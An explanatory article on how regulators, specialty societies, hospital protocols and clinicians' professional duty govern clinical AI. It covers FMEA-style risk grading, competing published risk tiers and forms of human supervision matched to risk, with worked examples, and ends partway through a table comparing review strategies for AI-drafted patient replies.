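# Clinical guidelines and protocols for AI: matching human supervision to risk

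## Who writes clinical rules for AI, and what force they have

Clinical guidelines and protocols for artificial intelligence (AI) are written rules that health services use to decide what an AI system may do in a patient's care and how closely a person must check it. A clinical practice guideline gives recommendations for a type of patient or task, and a professional or public body issues it after reviewing the evidence. A protocol sets out, step by step, who does what and when in one hospital or service. Medicine has long had both for drugs, operations and laboratory tests. AI adds the problem of supervision, which laws and policy papers tend to call human oversight. Supervision means whatever people do to check, correct or stop the system. A qualified person may check each output before it affects a patient (prior review), or the output may take effect without anyone looking at that case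 first (autonomous use). Much of the argument over clinical AI concerns how far a service may move from prior review towards autonomous use, for which tasks and on what evidence.

### What clinical AI does, and how many doctors use it

Software has supported clinical decisions for decades. In its *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025), the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care counts early programs that checked for drug interactions as AI. It warns clinicians that tools that learn from data or generate text carry substantially different risks from those older, rule-based programs.

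When drafting a supervision rule, it is useful to classify AI tools by their output. An image reader marks or classifies an X-ray, a scan, a slide or a photograph of the retina. A risk score is a number, such as the chance that a patient on a ward will deteriorate within a day. Text generators write letters, summaries of the record, or notes from the audio of a consultation (an "ambient scribe"). Agents start or change something, as when the controller of an insulin pump alters the dose without waiting for approval.

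Products can move from one of these kinds to another, or combine them. The Commission points out that a scribe becomes a medical device under Australian law if it starts adding recommended tests or treatments to its notes, and that a software update can cause this without anyone telling the clinician. In radiology, image reading and text generation have merged. *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) describes systems that take in a whole chest X-ray and draft the report for a radiologist to edit. As of June 2026, the US regulator had authorised none of them, but practices were already using them in research studies. Mosaic Clinical Technologies reported in *Mosaic Reporting Passes 100,000 Daily Radiology Reports* that, by its own count, its investigational models drafted reports for more than 37,000 examinations a day.

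The best-known figures on doctors' use of AI come from the American Medical Association (AMA), the US doctors' organisation, which has surveyed physicians on AI every year since 2023. In March, AMA (2026) reported that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023, and that the average physician has 2.3 uses for it, up from 1.1. The most common uses are summarising medical research and writing clinical documentation, so the 81% figure does not mean that four in five doctors let software diagnose. The announcement omits the sample size and response rate, though survey flaws alone are unlikely to explain a doubling in three years. Among the physicians surveyed, 88% worry about losing skills, and 85% want a say in whether their workplace adopts a tool.

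### Four layers of rules over one chest X-ray

Four different authors influence how a hospital uses software that looks for a collapsed lung, and each has a different kind of power.

The first source of rules is the regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration. FDA (2023) is its clearance letter for qXR-PTX-PE, Qure.ai's software for analysing frontal chest X-rays of adults for pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can collapse it) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). The software marks suspicious films in the worklist so that the radiologist can read them sooner. This is its intended use, meaning the task, patients, users and setting for which the developer has declared and tested the system. The software does not mark a location on the image or send active alerts, and its results are not for stand-alone clinical decisions. Qure.ai's summary adds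 that users should not rely on it to rule out either condition.

These terms bind the manufacturer. Qure.ai must register and list the device, report adverse events, follow manufacturing rules and keep its labelling truthful. If it marketed the software as a way to rule out a collapsed lung, the FDA could treat the device as misbranded and take the company to court. But US law leaves the practice of medicine largely outside the FDA's reach, so a physician who sent a breathless patient home because no flag had appeared would probably have broken no FDA rule.

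Clearance also applies to one product in one jurisdiction. The FDA separately cleared Qure.ai's second chest X-ray product, qXR-Detect, in February 2026 (Imaging Technology News, *Qure.ai's qXR-Detect nets six new indications cleared by the FDA*, 2026). It draws boxes around suspicious regions for emergency and family doctors as well as radiologists. In Europe, ChestLink holds the CE mark, the European certificate of conformity, for reporting normal chest X-rays with no radiologist involved. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that British hospitals cannot do the same, because they read the UK's radiation regulations as requiring a human operator to be the final signatory of every report, whatever certificate the software has. Other laws can add duties, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does for human oversight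 of high-risk systems.

Specialty societies also write clinical rules for AI. *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024), from the Royal College of Radiologists, the professional body for British radiologists and cancer doctors, sets minimum standards for the period between regulatory approval and routine use. As AuntMinnieEurope summarised them in *RCR releases medical imaging AI guidance*, the steps are to form a team and define the project, identify the available tools, generate evidence and evaluate the tool, then acquire and deploy it. A companion text, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, recommends what departments should monitor afterwards. The ACR–SIIM practice parameter is the American counterpart, and governments such as Singapore's have also written guidelines. A professional society generally cannot fine a hospital or close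 a department, but its guidelines have indirect force because inspectors, insurers and courts look to them when judging what competent practice would have been. A hospital that departs from a guideline should therefore record its reasons in writing.

The hospital's protocol turns these rules into specific instructions for staff. For the collapsed-lung software, it might require a radiologist to open every flagged film within thirty minutes, forbid anyone to discharge a patient because the software raised no flag, and name the person to call when the software is down. Staff must follow the protocol as a condition of their work, and anyone who ignores it can expect an incident review and perhaps disciplinary action, even if the patient comes to no harm. A protocol can be stricter than the clearance or the guideline, but it cannot permit what the law forbids. A British hospital, for example,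 could not use one to waive the signature requirement that Nash and colleagues describe.

The last layer is the clinician's professional duty, which licensing boards and courts enforce. The Australian Commission tells clinicians that they are accountable for every AI output that informs a decision, a finding or a record, must always review such outputs, and should use only tools their organisation has authorised or supplied. Clinicians who breach their professional duty can face a complaint, conditions on their licence or its loss, and a negligence claim. The duty applies wherever the clinician works, even where the other layers set no rule. But it is hard to apply to autonomous use. Manufacturers' instructions typically make the professional who uses the device responsible for the resulting decisions, and Nash and colleagues find it difficult to see how that could hold when no professional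 has looked at the film.

### Assistive, augmentative, autonomous: the billing classes

Writers on clinical AI often borrow their vocabulary from Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the set of codes American doctors and hospitals use to bill for services. The AMA maintains CPT, and *CPT Appendix S* sorts AI services by what the software delivers.

| Class | What the software delivers | What the physician does |
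|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Clinically relevant data, with no score, classification or conclusion | Interprets the data and writes the report |
| Augmentative | A new measure, such as an index or risk score, with no conclusion | Uses the measure in managing the patient |
| Autonomous, Level I | A diagnosis or a recommended intervention | Accepts or rejects it |
| Autonomous, Level II | A recommended action that will go ahead | Has a reasonable chance to stop it first |
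| Autonomous, Level III | An action that the software starts by itself | Reviews performance and intervenes if necessary |

National Law Review gives examples from the code set. An algorithm that assesses an electrocardiogram for the risk of cardiac dysfunction is assistive. A noninvasive estimate of how much a narrowed coronary artery restricts blood flow is augmentative. Automated reading of retinal images is autonomous at Level I. The AMA reported in *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* that one AI code existed when the scheme reached the CPT panel in 2021 and that the panel has since accepted 43. The panel revised the definitions in May 2026, largely because applicants and reviewers could not tell where assistive ended and augmentative began.

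In September, Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) called the revised classes logically unstable because they combine several axes of classification. The collapsed-lung software supports this criticism. It marks films as "suggestive of" pneumothorax, wording that Appendix S allows for assistive software. But an on-or-off flag is also a classification, which assistive software should not derive.

The word "autonomous" can mislead readers about supervision. At Level I, a physician still accepts or rejects every recommendation, which amounts to prior review. The AMA expects precise terms to help physicians judge how much oversight an algorithm needs, and the definitions of the three levels do help, but the label alone does not. National Law Review warns that an "autonomous" billing class should not suggest zero human oversight, and that billing status and FDA clearance are decided separately.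 A protocol that uses these labels should state the required check beside each one.

### Reading the accuracy figures

Every layer uses the same few statistics, and the FDA's file on qXR-PTX-PE has the counts needed to explain them. Qure.ai ran the software on 613 stored chest X-rays from US hospitals. Three experienced chest radiologists had determined which X-rays showed a pneumothorax.

| | Pneumothorax present | Pneumothorax absent | Total |
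|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 190 | 15 | 205 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 397 | 408 |
| Total | 201 | 412 | 613 |

Sensitivity is the share of films with a pneumothorax that the software flags, 190 of 201, or 94.5%. Specificity is the share of films without one that it does not flag, 397 of 412, or 96.4%. Both are calculated from the table's column totals. A doctor who sees the software's result wants to know whether the patient is ill, so she needs the predictive values. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged films that show a pneumothorax, 190 of 205, or 92.7%. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged films that do not show one, 397 of 408, or 97.3%.

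Predictive values depend heavily on how common the condition is. A third of the films in this test set showed it, but it is much rarer in ordinary practice. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* discusses an emergency department sample in which 4 of 346 chest X-rays, about 1.2%, showed a pneumothorax. If the software kept its sensitivity and specificity on 10,000 films at that rate, it would flag about 113 of the 120 true cases, miss 7, and raise about 360 false flags, so only about 24% of its flags would be right. Its negative predictive value would be 99.9%, compared with 98.8% for software that never flagged anything.

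The emergency department sample shows the same thing in real patients. The AI tested there found three of the four collapsed lungs, and its negative predictive value was 99.7%. Four cases are far too few to estimate sensitivity reliably, but they show that a product can miss a quarter of collapsed lungs and its maker can still advertise a nearly perfect figure.

Developers can also trade sensitivity against specificity by moving the threshold at which the software raises a flag. For the autonomous reporting of normal X-rays, Nash and colleagues cite studies in which raising sensitivity above 99% lowered specificity to between 28% and 67%. Such a system would clear about a quarter to two thirds of the normal X-rays, and radiologists would still have to read the rest.

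### What clearance leaves open

The FDA cleared qXR-PTX-PE through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market, in this case a triage product from Lunit. The file documents accuracy on stored images and the time a flag takes to reach the worklist (ten seconds on average). Neither figure shows whether a hospital's radiologists will open flagged films sooner, or whether any patient will do better as a result. Only 12 of the 613 pneumothorax test films came from sites known to be in the American South, so a hospital in Georgia has little evidence of how well the device will work there until it runs its own test.

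Experience elsewhere gives good reason for that check. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, reviewed trials of AI that helps doctors find early cancers during endoscopy. In a trial at one centre, AI cut the share of stomach tumours that doctors missed from 27.3% to 6.1%. A later trial across 24 hospitals, with 29,514 participants, measured how often doctors found such a tumour. They found one in 1.42% of people with AI and 1.25% without, which was not a significant difference. The trials measured different outcomes, so the comparison is rough, but a sceptical hospital should expect the benefit to shrink when AI moves from one expert centre to many ordinary ones. Time savings can also be small. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* reports a statistically significant cut in chest X-ray reading time of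 1.5 seconds a film, or under eight hours across 18,680 films.

Regulators know about the gap. A national commission on healthcare AI, set up by Britain's medicines and devices regulator (MHRA), took evidence over the winter of 2025–26. Of its 761 responses, 73% disagreed that the present framework is sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). The respondents were not a random sample, but the commission reached a similar view. It said existing approaches suit products that stay the same, while AI products change quickly and may perform differently between settings. The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026 in the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), and the government has not yet responded.

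Better regulation would still not settle who checks the software's output. The FDA file lists radiologists, clinicians and other suitably trained specialists as users of qXR-PTX-PE, and rules out using its results alone. It does not specify whether a junior doctor in the emergency department may act on a flag at night before a radiologist has seen the film, or how long an unflagged film may wait. Many text generators have no clearance to consult, because tools that only summarise or transcribe often fall outside the definition of a medical device. Summarising and transcribing are the uses physicians report most to the AMA, and their supervision depends entirely on guidelines, protocols and the clinician's own duty.

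## Grading the risk of a clinical use of AI

Before a hospital can decide who checks an AI system's output, it has to know how much harm a wrong output could do. The people drafting the protocol define the use, list the ways it can fail, grade each failure on a few criteria, and combine the grades into a tier that sets how much supervision the use needs. Several groups have published tiers for clinical AI since 2025. These tiers are based on judgement rather than trials, and the groups disagree about some of the most common uses, so a service that copies one set should know how it differs from the others.

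### Define the use first

A definition of a clinical use needs to state the task, the patients, the setting and the user. "Summarising records with a language model" is too vague to grade. A usable definition would be "A language model drafts a one-page summary of the past year's record for adults attending a booked blood-pressure review, and the family doctor reads it before the patient comes in."

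Each use of a model needs its own risk grade, because the harm depends on what somebody does with the output. Suppose a model's summary leaves out a blood test showing that the patient's kidneys have begun to fail. If a doctor uses it at a blood-pressure review, the patient may mention the test, and the doctor will probably order another before changing any tablets. If she chooses the wrong tablet, she can usually change it at the next visit. In intensive care, a doctor might use the same summary to set a dose of gentamicin, an antibiotic that is cleared by the kidneys and can permanently damage hearing. There the patient is sedated and cannot mention the missing test, and a nurse gives the dose within the hour.

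Devanand, Verghese and colleagues (2026), in *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care*, set risk tiers by clinical consequence, regardless of how sophisticated the model is. The same output can therefore be acceptable in one setting and unacceptable in another. Even in teaching, helping a trainee revise for an exam is in the lowest tier, but explaining a procedure the trainee may soon perform is in the next tier up, because a trainee who has learned a wrong resuscitation algorithm may use it on a patient.

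General-purpose language models are difficult to grade for risk. In *Walking backward to ensure risk management of large language models in medicine*, Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt point out that risk management under the EU's medical device rules starts from a clear intended use, which is hard to state for a model that will attempt almost any task. They suggest working backward from the users and what they do. A hospital that has bought a general chatbot would therefore grade each way its staff use it and forbid the uses it has not graded.

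### List the ways it can fail

Hospitals already have a method for the next step, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team lists what could go wrong at each point in a process. Teams have used it for chemotherapy, radiotherapy and intravenous drugs. There is no obvious point at which the list is complete. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy at a British centre, notes that published analyses of radiosurgery listed from 86 to 409 failures. The number probably depends as much on the team as on the treatment.

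The list of what can go wrong with AI should go well beyond wrong answers. *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?* (Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu, 2025) lists patients unlike those in the training data, old equipment that will not work with the software, poor fit with the way staff work, and biased data that harms some groups more than others. A model can also predict the wrong thing accurately. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that US health systems used to decide who should get extra help managing their care. It predicted future cost as a stand-in for future need. Because health services had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm selected too few Black patients.

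False alarms and misses need separate entries because they hurt patients in different ways. A false sepsis alert takes up nurses' time and may lead to unnecessary antibiotics, while a missed case may lead to death. The list should also include timing and presentation. Abdelqader and colleagues describe sound tools that fail because the output arrives too late, is hard to find in the record, or appears so often that staff stop looking.

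For the summary of a patient's record, a first list of possible failures might include omitting a result, inventing a diagnosis, giving last year's dose as the current one, and copying in another patient's result. The team should add the case where everything in the summary is accurate, but the doctor reads it instead of the record and misses something that only the record contains.

### Grade each failure on five criteria

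**Severity** is the worst harm that the failure could credibly cause. This excludes far-fetched harms because even a misdirected appointment letter could conceivably lead to a death, and a team that counted such harms would put every use in the top tier.

**Probability** is usually the hardest to grade. *Large language models in healthcare*, a review of 78 studies, found that 69 used benchmarks or simulations and only nine reported integration into real care. A developer's figure may not apply locally. Abdelqader and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used. When researchers tested it at a large academic centre, it missed two thirds of patients with sepsis, yet raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations. A team with no local figure would do better to assume a high probability and lower it after testing.

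**Reversibility** is whether someone can undo the decision before the harm becomes permanent. For example, a clinic can recall a referral letter but not an injection.

**Detection** is the chance that someone will notice the error in time. Language models' errors are hard to notice because, for example, an invented potassium level looks exactly like a real one.

**Exposure** is the number of patients the use will reach. Software differs most from a single doctor in its exposure, but neither the three criteria that Devanand and colleagues use nor the three factors in Allen and colleagues' formula include it separately. At Mosaic Clinical Technologies' 37,000 draft radiology reports a day, an error that affects one report in 10,000 would occur three or four times a day.

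The two uses of the summary come out like this:

| Criterion | Blood-pressure review | Intensive-care dose |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | A late diagnosis or an unsuitable tablet | Deafness, further kidney damage or death |
| Probability | Lower: the record is short and changes slowly | Higher: results change by the hour |
| Reversibility | The doctor can change the tablet | Nobody can take back the dose |
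| Detection | The patient or a repeat test may reveal the omission | The patient is sedated and the dose is due |
| Exposure | Possibly thousands of visits a week | A few dozen beds |

The routine visit looks worse only in the exposure row. The team still has to combine the five rows into one tier, and the usual arithmetic for this has a serious fault.

### How multiplied scores hide a fatal failure

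*Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* describes standard FMEA, in which the team scores severity, occurrence and detectability from 1 to 10 and multiplies the scores to get the risk priority number. Detectability is scored in reverse, so a high score means that people are unlikely to catch the failure.

A team might grade two possible failures of an AI summary in intensive care. In the first, the summary omits that the patient's kidneys are failing, and the patient gets a fatal overdose. The team scores this failure 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detectability. In the second, the summary contains an out-of-date physiotherapy plan, and the patient has a wasted session. The team scores this failure 4 on all three.

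10 × 2 × 2 = 40

4 × 4 × 4 = 64

A team working down the list would fix the physiotherapy plan first.

The fatal overdose is rare and staff usually catch it, which could justify that order. *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability* has a scoring table in which an occurrence score of 2 means once in six years and a detectability score of 2 means an 80–90% chance of detection. Scores of 4 mean once in eight months and a 60–70% chance. At the midpoints of these ranges, the overdose gets past the staff about once in 40 years and the wasted session about every 23 months, or 21 times in the same 40 years. So the physiotherapy plan should come first only if 21 wasted sessions are worse than one death. Multiplying the scores implies that they are, because it counts a death, scored 10, as two and a half times as bad as a wasted session, scored 4.

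*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* explains that the problem arises because the scores are ordinal, meaning they rank things without measuring the distance between them. A 4 is higher than a 2 but not necessarily twice as much, so the product of three such scores has no clear meaning. The intensive-care table shows this for occurrence too, where an event scored 4 is nine times as frequent as one scored 2.

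A cut-off makes the fault more dangerous because a severe failure can fall below it. *Introducing a change in hospital policy using FMEA methodology* describes a hospital that was changing how it supplied potassium chloride, which can stop the heart if staff give it wrongly. The team decided to deal first with failures scoring above 300. Under that rule, a failure with the maximum severity of 10 and scores of 5 for occurrence and detectability has to wait, because it scores only 250 (10 × 5 × 5). *Proactive risk assessment and nursing risk management in chemotherapy drugs* warns that cautious raters score the same failure higher than optimistic ones, and that a very serious but rare event can score about the same as a milder, frequent one.

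The repair is to let severity alone set a minimum tier. With three tiers, the rule could read:

| Severity score | Minimum tier |
|---|---|
| 9–10 | Tier 3, whatever the other scores |
| 7–8 | Tier 2 |
| 1–6 | Tier 1 |

High probability, poor detection, irreversibility and wide exposure can then raise a failure above its minimum tier, but nothing can lower it below that tier. The use as a whole takes the highest tier assigned to any of its failures. The overdose goes straight to Tier 3 despite its score of 40. The physiotherapy plan starts in Tier 1, and the team may move it up if it affects hundreds of patients. The team can still use the risk priority number as a rough guide to the order of work within a tier.

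This rule will put almost any use that touches a drug chart in Tier 3, and a team eager to proceed will be tempted to score a severity as 8 when it should be 9. Writing down what each severity score means, before anyone discusses a particular product, makes that harder. A team can also narrow the use. If the hospital forbids staff to set doses from the summary, and staff do check the record for the kidney results, the team can take the overdose off the list and put the rest of the use in a lower tier.

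### Where the published schemes disagree

Devanand and colleagues sort uses of language models in intensive care into three tiers. Tier 1 covers uses where errors are easy to spot and reverse. Tier 2 outputs may inform a clinician's reasoning but don't directly determine treatment. Tier 3 covers decisions where a mistake could do irreversible harm, and they want it kept out of routine care and limited to governed research or formal pilots. The six authors agreed on the tiers among themselves and call the result hypothesis-generating.

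*Self-regulating the use of large language models in clinical practice* (Mohammad and colleagues, 2026) sorts clinical uses of large language models into four tiers of risk, which are low, moderate, high and critical. Abdelqader and colleagues grade uses as green, yellow or red. Green uses need ordinary professional review. Yellow uses need guardrails such as local validation, mandatory human review and an audit trail. Clinicians should avoid red uses unless formal evidence and governance support them. Allen and colleagues sort uses into minimal, moderate and high risk, which they also call standard, innovative and experimental use.

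These are their placements of some borderline tasks:

| Task | Devanand and colleagues | Mohammad and colleagues | Abdelqader and colleagues | Allen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | Tier 1 | High | Not listed | Minimal |
| Record summary for a clinician | Tier 2 for ward rounds | Moderate | Green, but yellow for medication | Not listed |
| Triage | Tier 3 | Moderate for symptom checkers, high for telehealth support | Red if unsupervised | Moderate for emergency acuity |
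| Image analysis | Outside the scheme | High for predicting cancer | Yellow | Minimal |

The supervision required for an AI-written discharge summary can vary greatly with the grading scheme. Allen and colleagues would let a hospital introduce these summaries with minimal human oversight and regular audits. Devanand and colleagues also place them in their lowest tier, but treat the output as an editable draft that a clinician must review before use. Mohammad and colleagues place both discharge summaries and consent forms in the high tier, which requires formal clinical validation, approval by several disciplines and continuous monitoring.

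Placing this document in the lowest tier assumes that errors are easy to spot, but they often are not. The family doctor who reads the summary was not at the hospital. If it still lists a drug that the ward stopped, she has no reason to doubt the entry and may keep prescribing the drug. Abdelqader and colleagues separate summaries of medication from summaries of the chart. A protocol could likewise grade the medication list and the account of the admission as separate uses, and require a closer check of the list.

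Case summaries for tumour boards, the meetings where specialists agree a cancer patient's treatment, seem to belong in Tier 2, where Devanand and colleagues put the ward-round summary. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a review, classes case summarisation as low-risk administrative work. But the specialists choose a treatment partly from that summary, and leaving out a secondary tumour could change their choice.

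Some of the disagreement over triage comes from the label, which covers several uses. It can mean a symptom checker that advises someone at home whether to see a doctor, software that sorts patients in an emergency department, or a system for deciding who gets an intensive-care bed. A full definition of the use would separate these, but some disagreement would remain, because Allen and colleagues place emergency acuity in the middle category, where a hospital may proceed with approval from a research ethics committee, regular human oversight and a comparative study.

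### A formula that includes uncertainty

Allen and colleagues go further than a list of examples. Their decision algorithm takes a hospital through the scientific case for the system, the practical obstacles to using it, and then the harms and benefits. For the last step they give a formula:

risk = probability of harm × severity of harm × uncertainty

They define uncertainty as 1 divided by confidence, where confidence runs from 0 to 1. If a harm has a 1% probability and a severity of 50, and the team's confidence in those estimates is 0.5, the risk is 0.01 × 50 × 2 = 1. If the evidence is poor and confidence is only 0.1, the risk rises to 5. Including uncertainty, which the standard FMEA score omits, is sensible because an untested product should get a worse grade than a tested one with the same apparent error rate.

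Allen and colleagues calculate expected benefit in the same way as risk, as probability × size × uncertainty. The fall in confidence from 0.5 to 0.1 therefore also multiplies the benefit by five, and the balance between risk and benefit stays the same. Taken literally, the formula makes a product look more beneficial when less is known about it. A hospital that borrows the idea should multiply benefits by confidence instead of dividing by it. In practice the formula is a guide to discussion, since Allen and colleagues deliberately set no numerical boundaries between their categories and expect the clinicians to weigh the results together.

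Their categories also depend heavily on how far a use departs from accepted practice. They put AI that selects embryos in the high category but AI that allocates livers for transplant in the moderate one, though they describe errors in liver allocation as having life-or-death consequences. If the severity of possible errors set a minimum category, liver allocation would be in the top one.

They say that when nobody can tell whether the benefits outweigh the risks, the hospital should consult widely, including experts from other countries and with other values. The hospital should reject the proposal if those consulted agree that it should not go ahead, but may consider it if reasonable disagreement persists. That seems fair for a use whose worst failure is an inconvenience. If the worst failure is a death, a cautious hospital might prefer to wait until the experts agree that the use is worth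 trying.

Different schemes can rate the same use of AI differently, so a protocol that uses the term "moderate risk" should specify whose definition it follows. Allen and colleagues' main example is Consent-GPT, a chatbot that would talk patients through an operation before they consent to it. They rate it moderate risk but expect regulators in the EU and Singapore to class it as high risk. Singapore's AI in Healthcare Guidelines (AIHGle), first published in 2021, would add expectations about clinical governance, transparency, human oversight and monitoring after deployment.

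The schemes also differ on whether better evidence can lower a grade. Allen and colleagues say it can, because more data changes the probability and reduces the uncertainty, and they expect uses to move between categories in both directions. Devanand and colleagues tie the tier to the clinical consequence, so drug dosing stays in the same tier even if the model improves. The minimum tier follows Devanand and colleagues on severity, but good evidence can still lower any part of the grade that came from the other criteria.

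### Inherent and residual risk

The American Medical Informatics Association's *Proposed Policy Positions*, a draft on human oversight of decision-support software, states the common view that the higher the potential risk of harm, the greater the need for human oversight. It then states that the degree of human supervision determines how risky a tool is. Both statements are reasonable, but a hospital that follows them together will repeatedly add and remove the same supervision. Suppose it grades AI dose suggestions as high risk and has a pharmacist check each one. With that check in place, the tool counts as lower risk and needs less supervision. The hospital therefore drops the check, which makes the tool high risk again.

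The traffic-light scheme has the same difficulty, because its categories already include the level of supervision. Abdelqader and colleagues rate chart summaries green when they are "for clinician review" and triage red when it is unsupervised. A clinician can use these ratings to check whether an existing arrangement is acceptable, but someone writing a protocol can't use them to decide whether to require a review.

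Using two separate grades avoids circular reasoning about risk and supervision. Inherent risk is the risk before the team counts any supervision, and it determines the minimum supervision required. Residual risk is the risk that remains with supervision and other safeguards in place, and it determines whether the use may go ahead. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* uses a scale close to an inherent grade, with four levels, R0 to R3, based on how severe and how direct the harm would be if the agent were wrong. Decision support is R2, the second-highest level, even when a clinician signs off every output.

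Say the software makes 2,000 dose suggestions a month and 1% of them would harm the patient. The inherent risk is 20 harmful doses a month. If the pharmacist detects and corrects 80% of these, a share known as the catch rate, four still reach patients:

20 × (1 − 0.80) = 4

The pharmacist's check makes harm to patients less frequent, but an overdose that gets through is just as severe. The lower figure is no reason to drop the check, since the number would return to 20 without the pharmacist. The hospital also has to measure the 80% catch rate, because people catch fewer AI errors than they expect to.

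When a team grades inherent risk, it is most likely to count supervision by mistake when it scores detection. The overdose in the FMEA example scored 2 for detectability, meaning that staff would catch it 80–90% of the time. If a pharmacist's check accounts for most of those catches, the team has already counted the supervision it is supposed to be deciding on. If the team assumed instead that nobody was assigned to check, detectability might be 9, which would raise the product from 40 to 180. For the inherent grade, the team should count only the chance that the error would come to light in ordinary care, as when a patient says that she has never had diabetes.

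The team can then score the same failure again with the safeguards in place. According to the chemotherapy analysis, this before-and-after comparison is one of the better uses of a risk priority number, despite its faults. Four uncaught harmful doses a month is almost certainly too many, in which case the hospital has to add another safeguard, narrow the AI's use, or leave the dosing to its doctors and pharmacists.

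## Choosing and writing the supervision rule

A pharmacist who spends three minutes checking each of 2,000 AI dose suggestions a month will spend 100 hours on the task. Few hospitals have the staff time to do that for every use of AI, so they need to match the supervision to the risk grade. They then have to write the rule precisely enough for a nurse on a night shift to follow it. "Human oversight" is too broad a term because it covers two different tasks, and a hospital could do one well and neglect the other. Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, point out that under EU law it can mean verifying an output, such as a suspected tumour, or making sure that the system works properly, for instance by reviewing its logs.

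### Five forms of supervision, from closest to loosest

The closest form of supervision is independent human judgment. A clinician looks at the scan or the patient and records a conclusion before seeing the AI's output, much as two readers judge the same mammogram in many breast screening programmes. This suits serious decisions that the clinician can make from the same material as the AI, such as whether a scan shows cancer. It saves no reading time, because the clinician still does all the original work and then has to resolve any disagreement. It typically fails when the clinician gives up a correct conclusion because the software contradicts it. The protocol needs a rule for settling disagreements that doesn't presume either side is right. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, cite a study in which generative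 AI extracted quality measures from hospital records. Human error explained nearly half of the discrepancies between the AI and the human abstractors.

Under prior review, the clinician sees the AI's output before she has formed her own view. This suits work that is quicker to check than to do, such as a draft letter. If the tool doubles its output, the reviewers' work doubles too. Prior review typically fails when the clinician approves output without really checking it, often because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Managers will struggle to see this in the records because, as Poursoltan and colleagues note, a reviewer who changes very little may have received good drafts or may not have read them properly.

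Under selective review, a person checks only some outputs before they take effect, such as those with a high risk score or low confidence. Some models can also return "I don't know" instead of an answer. A statistical method called conformal prediction lets a model do this when a patient is unlike those in its training data. Selective review suits high-volume work in which most cases are easy and the hospital has tested the rule that picks out the hard ones. It takes less reading time than reviewing every output, but someone has to build and test that rule. It typically fails when the model is confident but wrong, because no one reviews that output.

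Somebody also has to choose the cut-off, which hospitals can easily overlook. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, call a consequential choice, such as a threshold, an "unclaimed decision" when nobody clearly takes responsibility for justifying it to the public. A hospital that keeps the vendor's default setting without discussing it has probably made an unclaimed decision. The protocol should name the person or committee that sets the cut-off.

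In a retrospective audit, staff check a sample of outputs after they have taken effect. This suits errors that staff can still correct, such as a wrong billing code. It may also be the only practical option for a chatbot that talks to patients, since a clinician cannot sit in on every conversation. The cost is low and predictable. But the patient has already received the error by the time staff check, and the sample is often too small. If 20 of 1,000 outputs contain a harmful error and the auditor reads 50 at random, she will find one on average, and none in more than a third of such audits. Timing matters as much as sample size. Staff can still correct a wrong appointment for next week if they audit the next morning, but not if they audit monthly.

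Monitoring totals is the loosest form of supervision. Staff don't routinely read individual outputs, but they watch figures such as the number of completed tasks, the rate at which the system passes cases to a person, and the number of corrections and complaints. This suits minor, predefined actions such as appointment reminders, and needs little more than a dashboard and someone with time to look at it. Its typical failure is missing a fault that affects a small group of patients, because the fault barely changes the totals.

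Totals can also change for reasons unrelated to the model's quality. Poursoltan and colleagues describe how a risk score that works well appears to become less accurate, because nurses act on its alerts and fewer high-risk patients deteriorate. A manager who watched only the accuracy figure might switch off a tool that was helping.

A hospital can combine these forms, and using a looser one is not a sign of progress. Poursoltan and colleagues say that greater automation is not inherently the preferred endpoint and that human review may remain the right long-term arrangement for many uses. With the three risk tiers that follow from severity, a protocol could start from these minimums:

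| Tier | Minimum supervision at the start |
|---|---|
| 3 | Prior review of every output, with the clinician's own judgment first where that is practical |
| 2 | Prior review of every output, or selective review plus an audit of the outputs that nobody reads |
| 1 | Retrospective audit, or totals only where a single error could do almost no harm |

Tier 2 offers a choice between reading everything and reading a selection, and the team can compare the two with a short calculation.

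### Reading 300 drafts instead of 1,000

A hypothetical clinic uses an AI system to draft 1,000 replies a week to patients' messages, and 20 of those drafts contain an error that would harm the patient. The clinic does not use the AI for messages about urgent symptoms or drug doses, and its team has graded the remaining use as Tier 2. The clinic must decide whether nurses should read every draft or only the 300 that a scoring tool ranks as riskiest.

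The number of harmful errors that reach patients each week is

20 × (1 − s × c)

where s is the share of the errors that are in the drafts the nurses read, and c is the nurses' catch rate for those drafts. If the nurses read everything, s is 1. If the riskiest 300 drafts contain 16 of the 20 errors, s is 0.8.

| Drafts the nurses read | s | c | Harmful errors reaching patients |
|---|---|---|---|
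| All 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 8.0 |
| Riskiest 300 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 10.4 |
| Riskiest 300 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| 300 at random | 0.3 | 0.8 | 15.2 |

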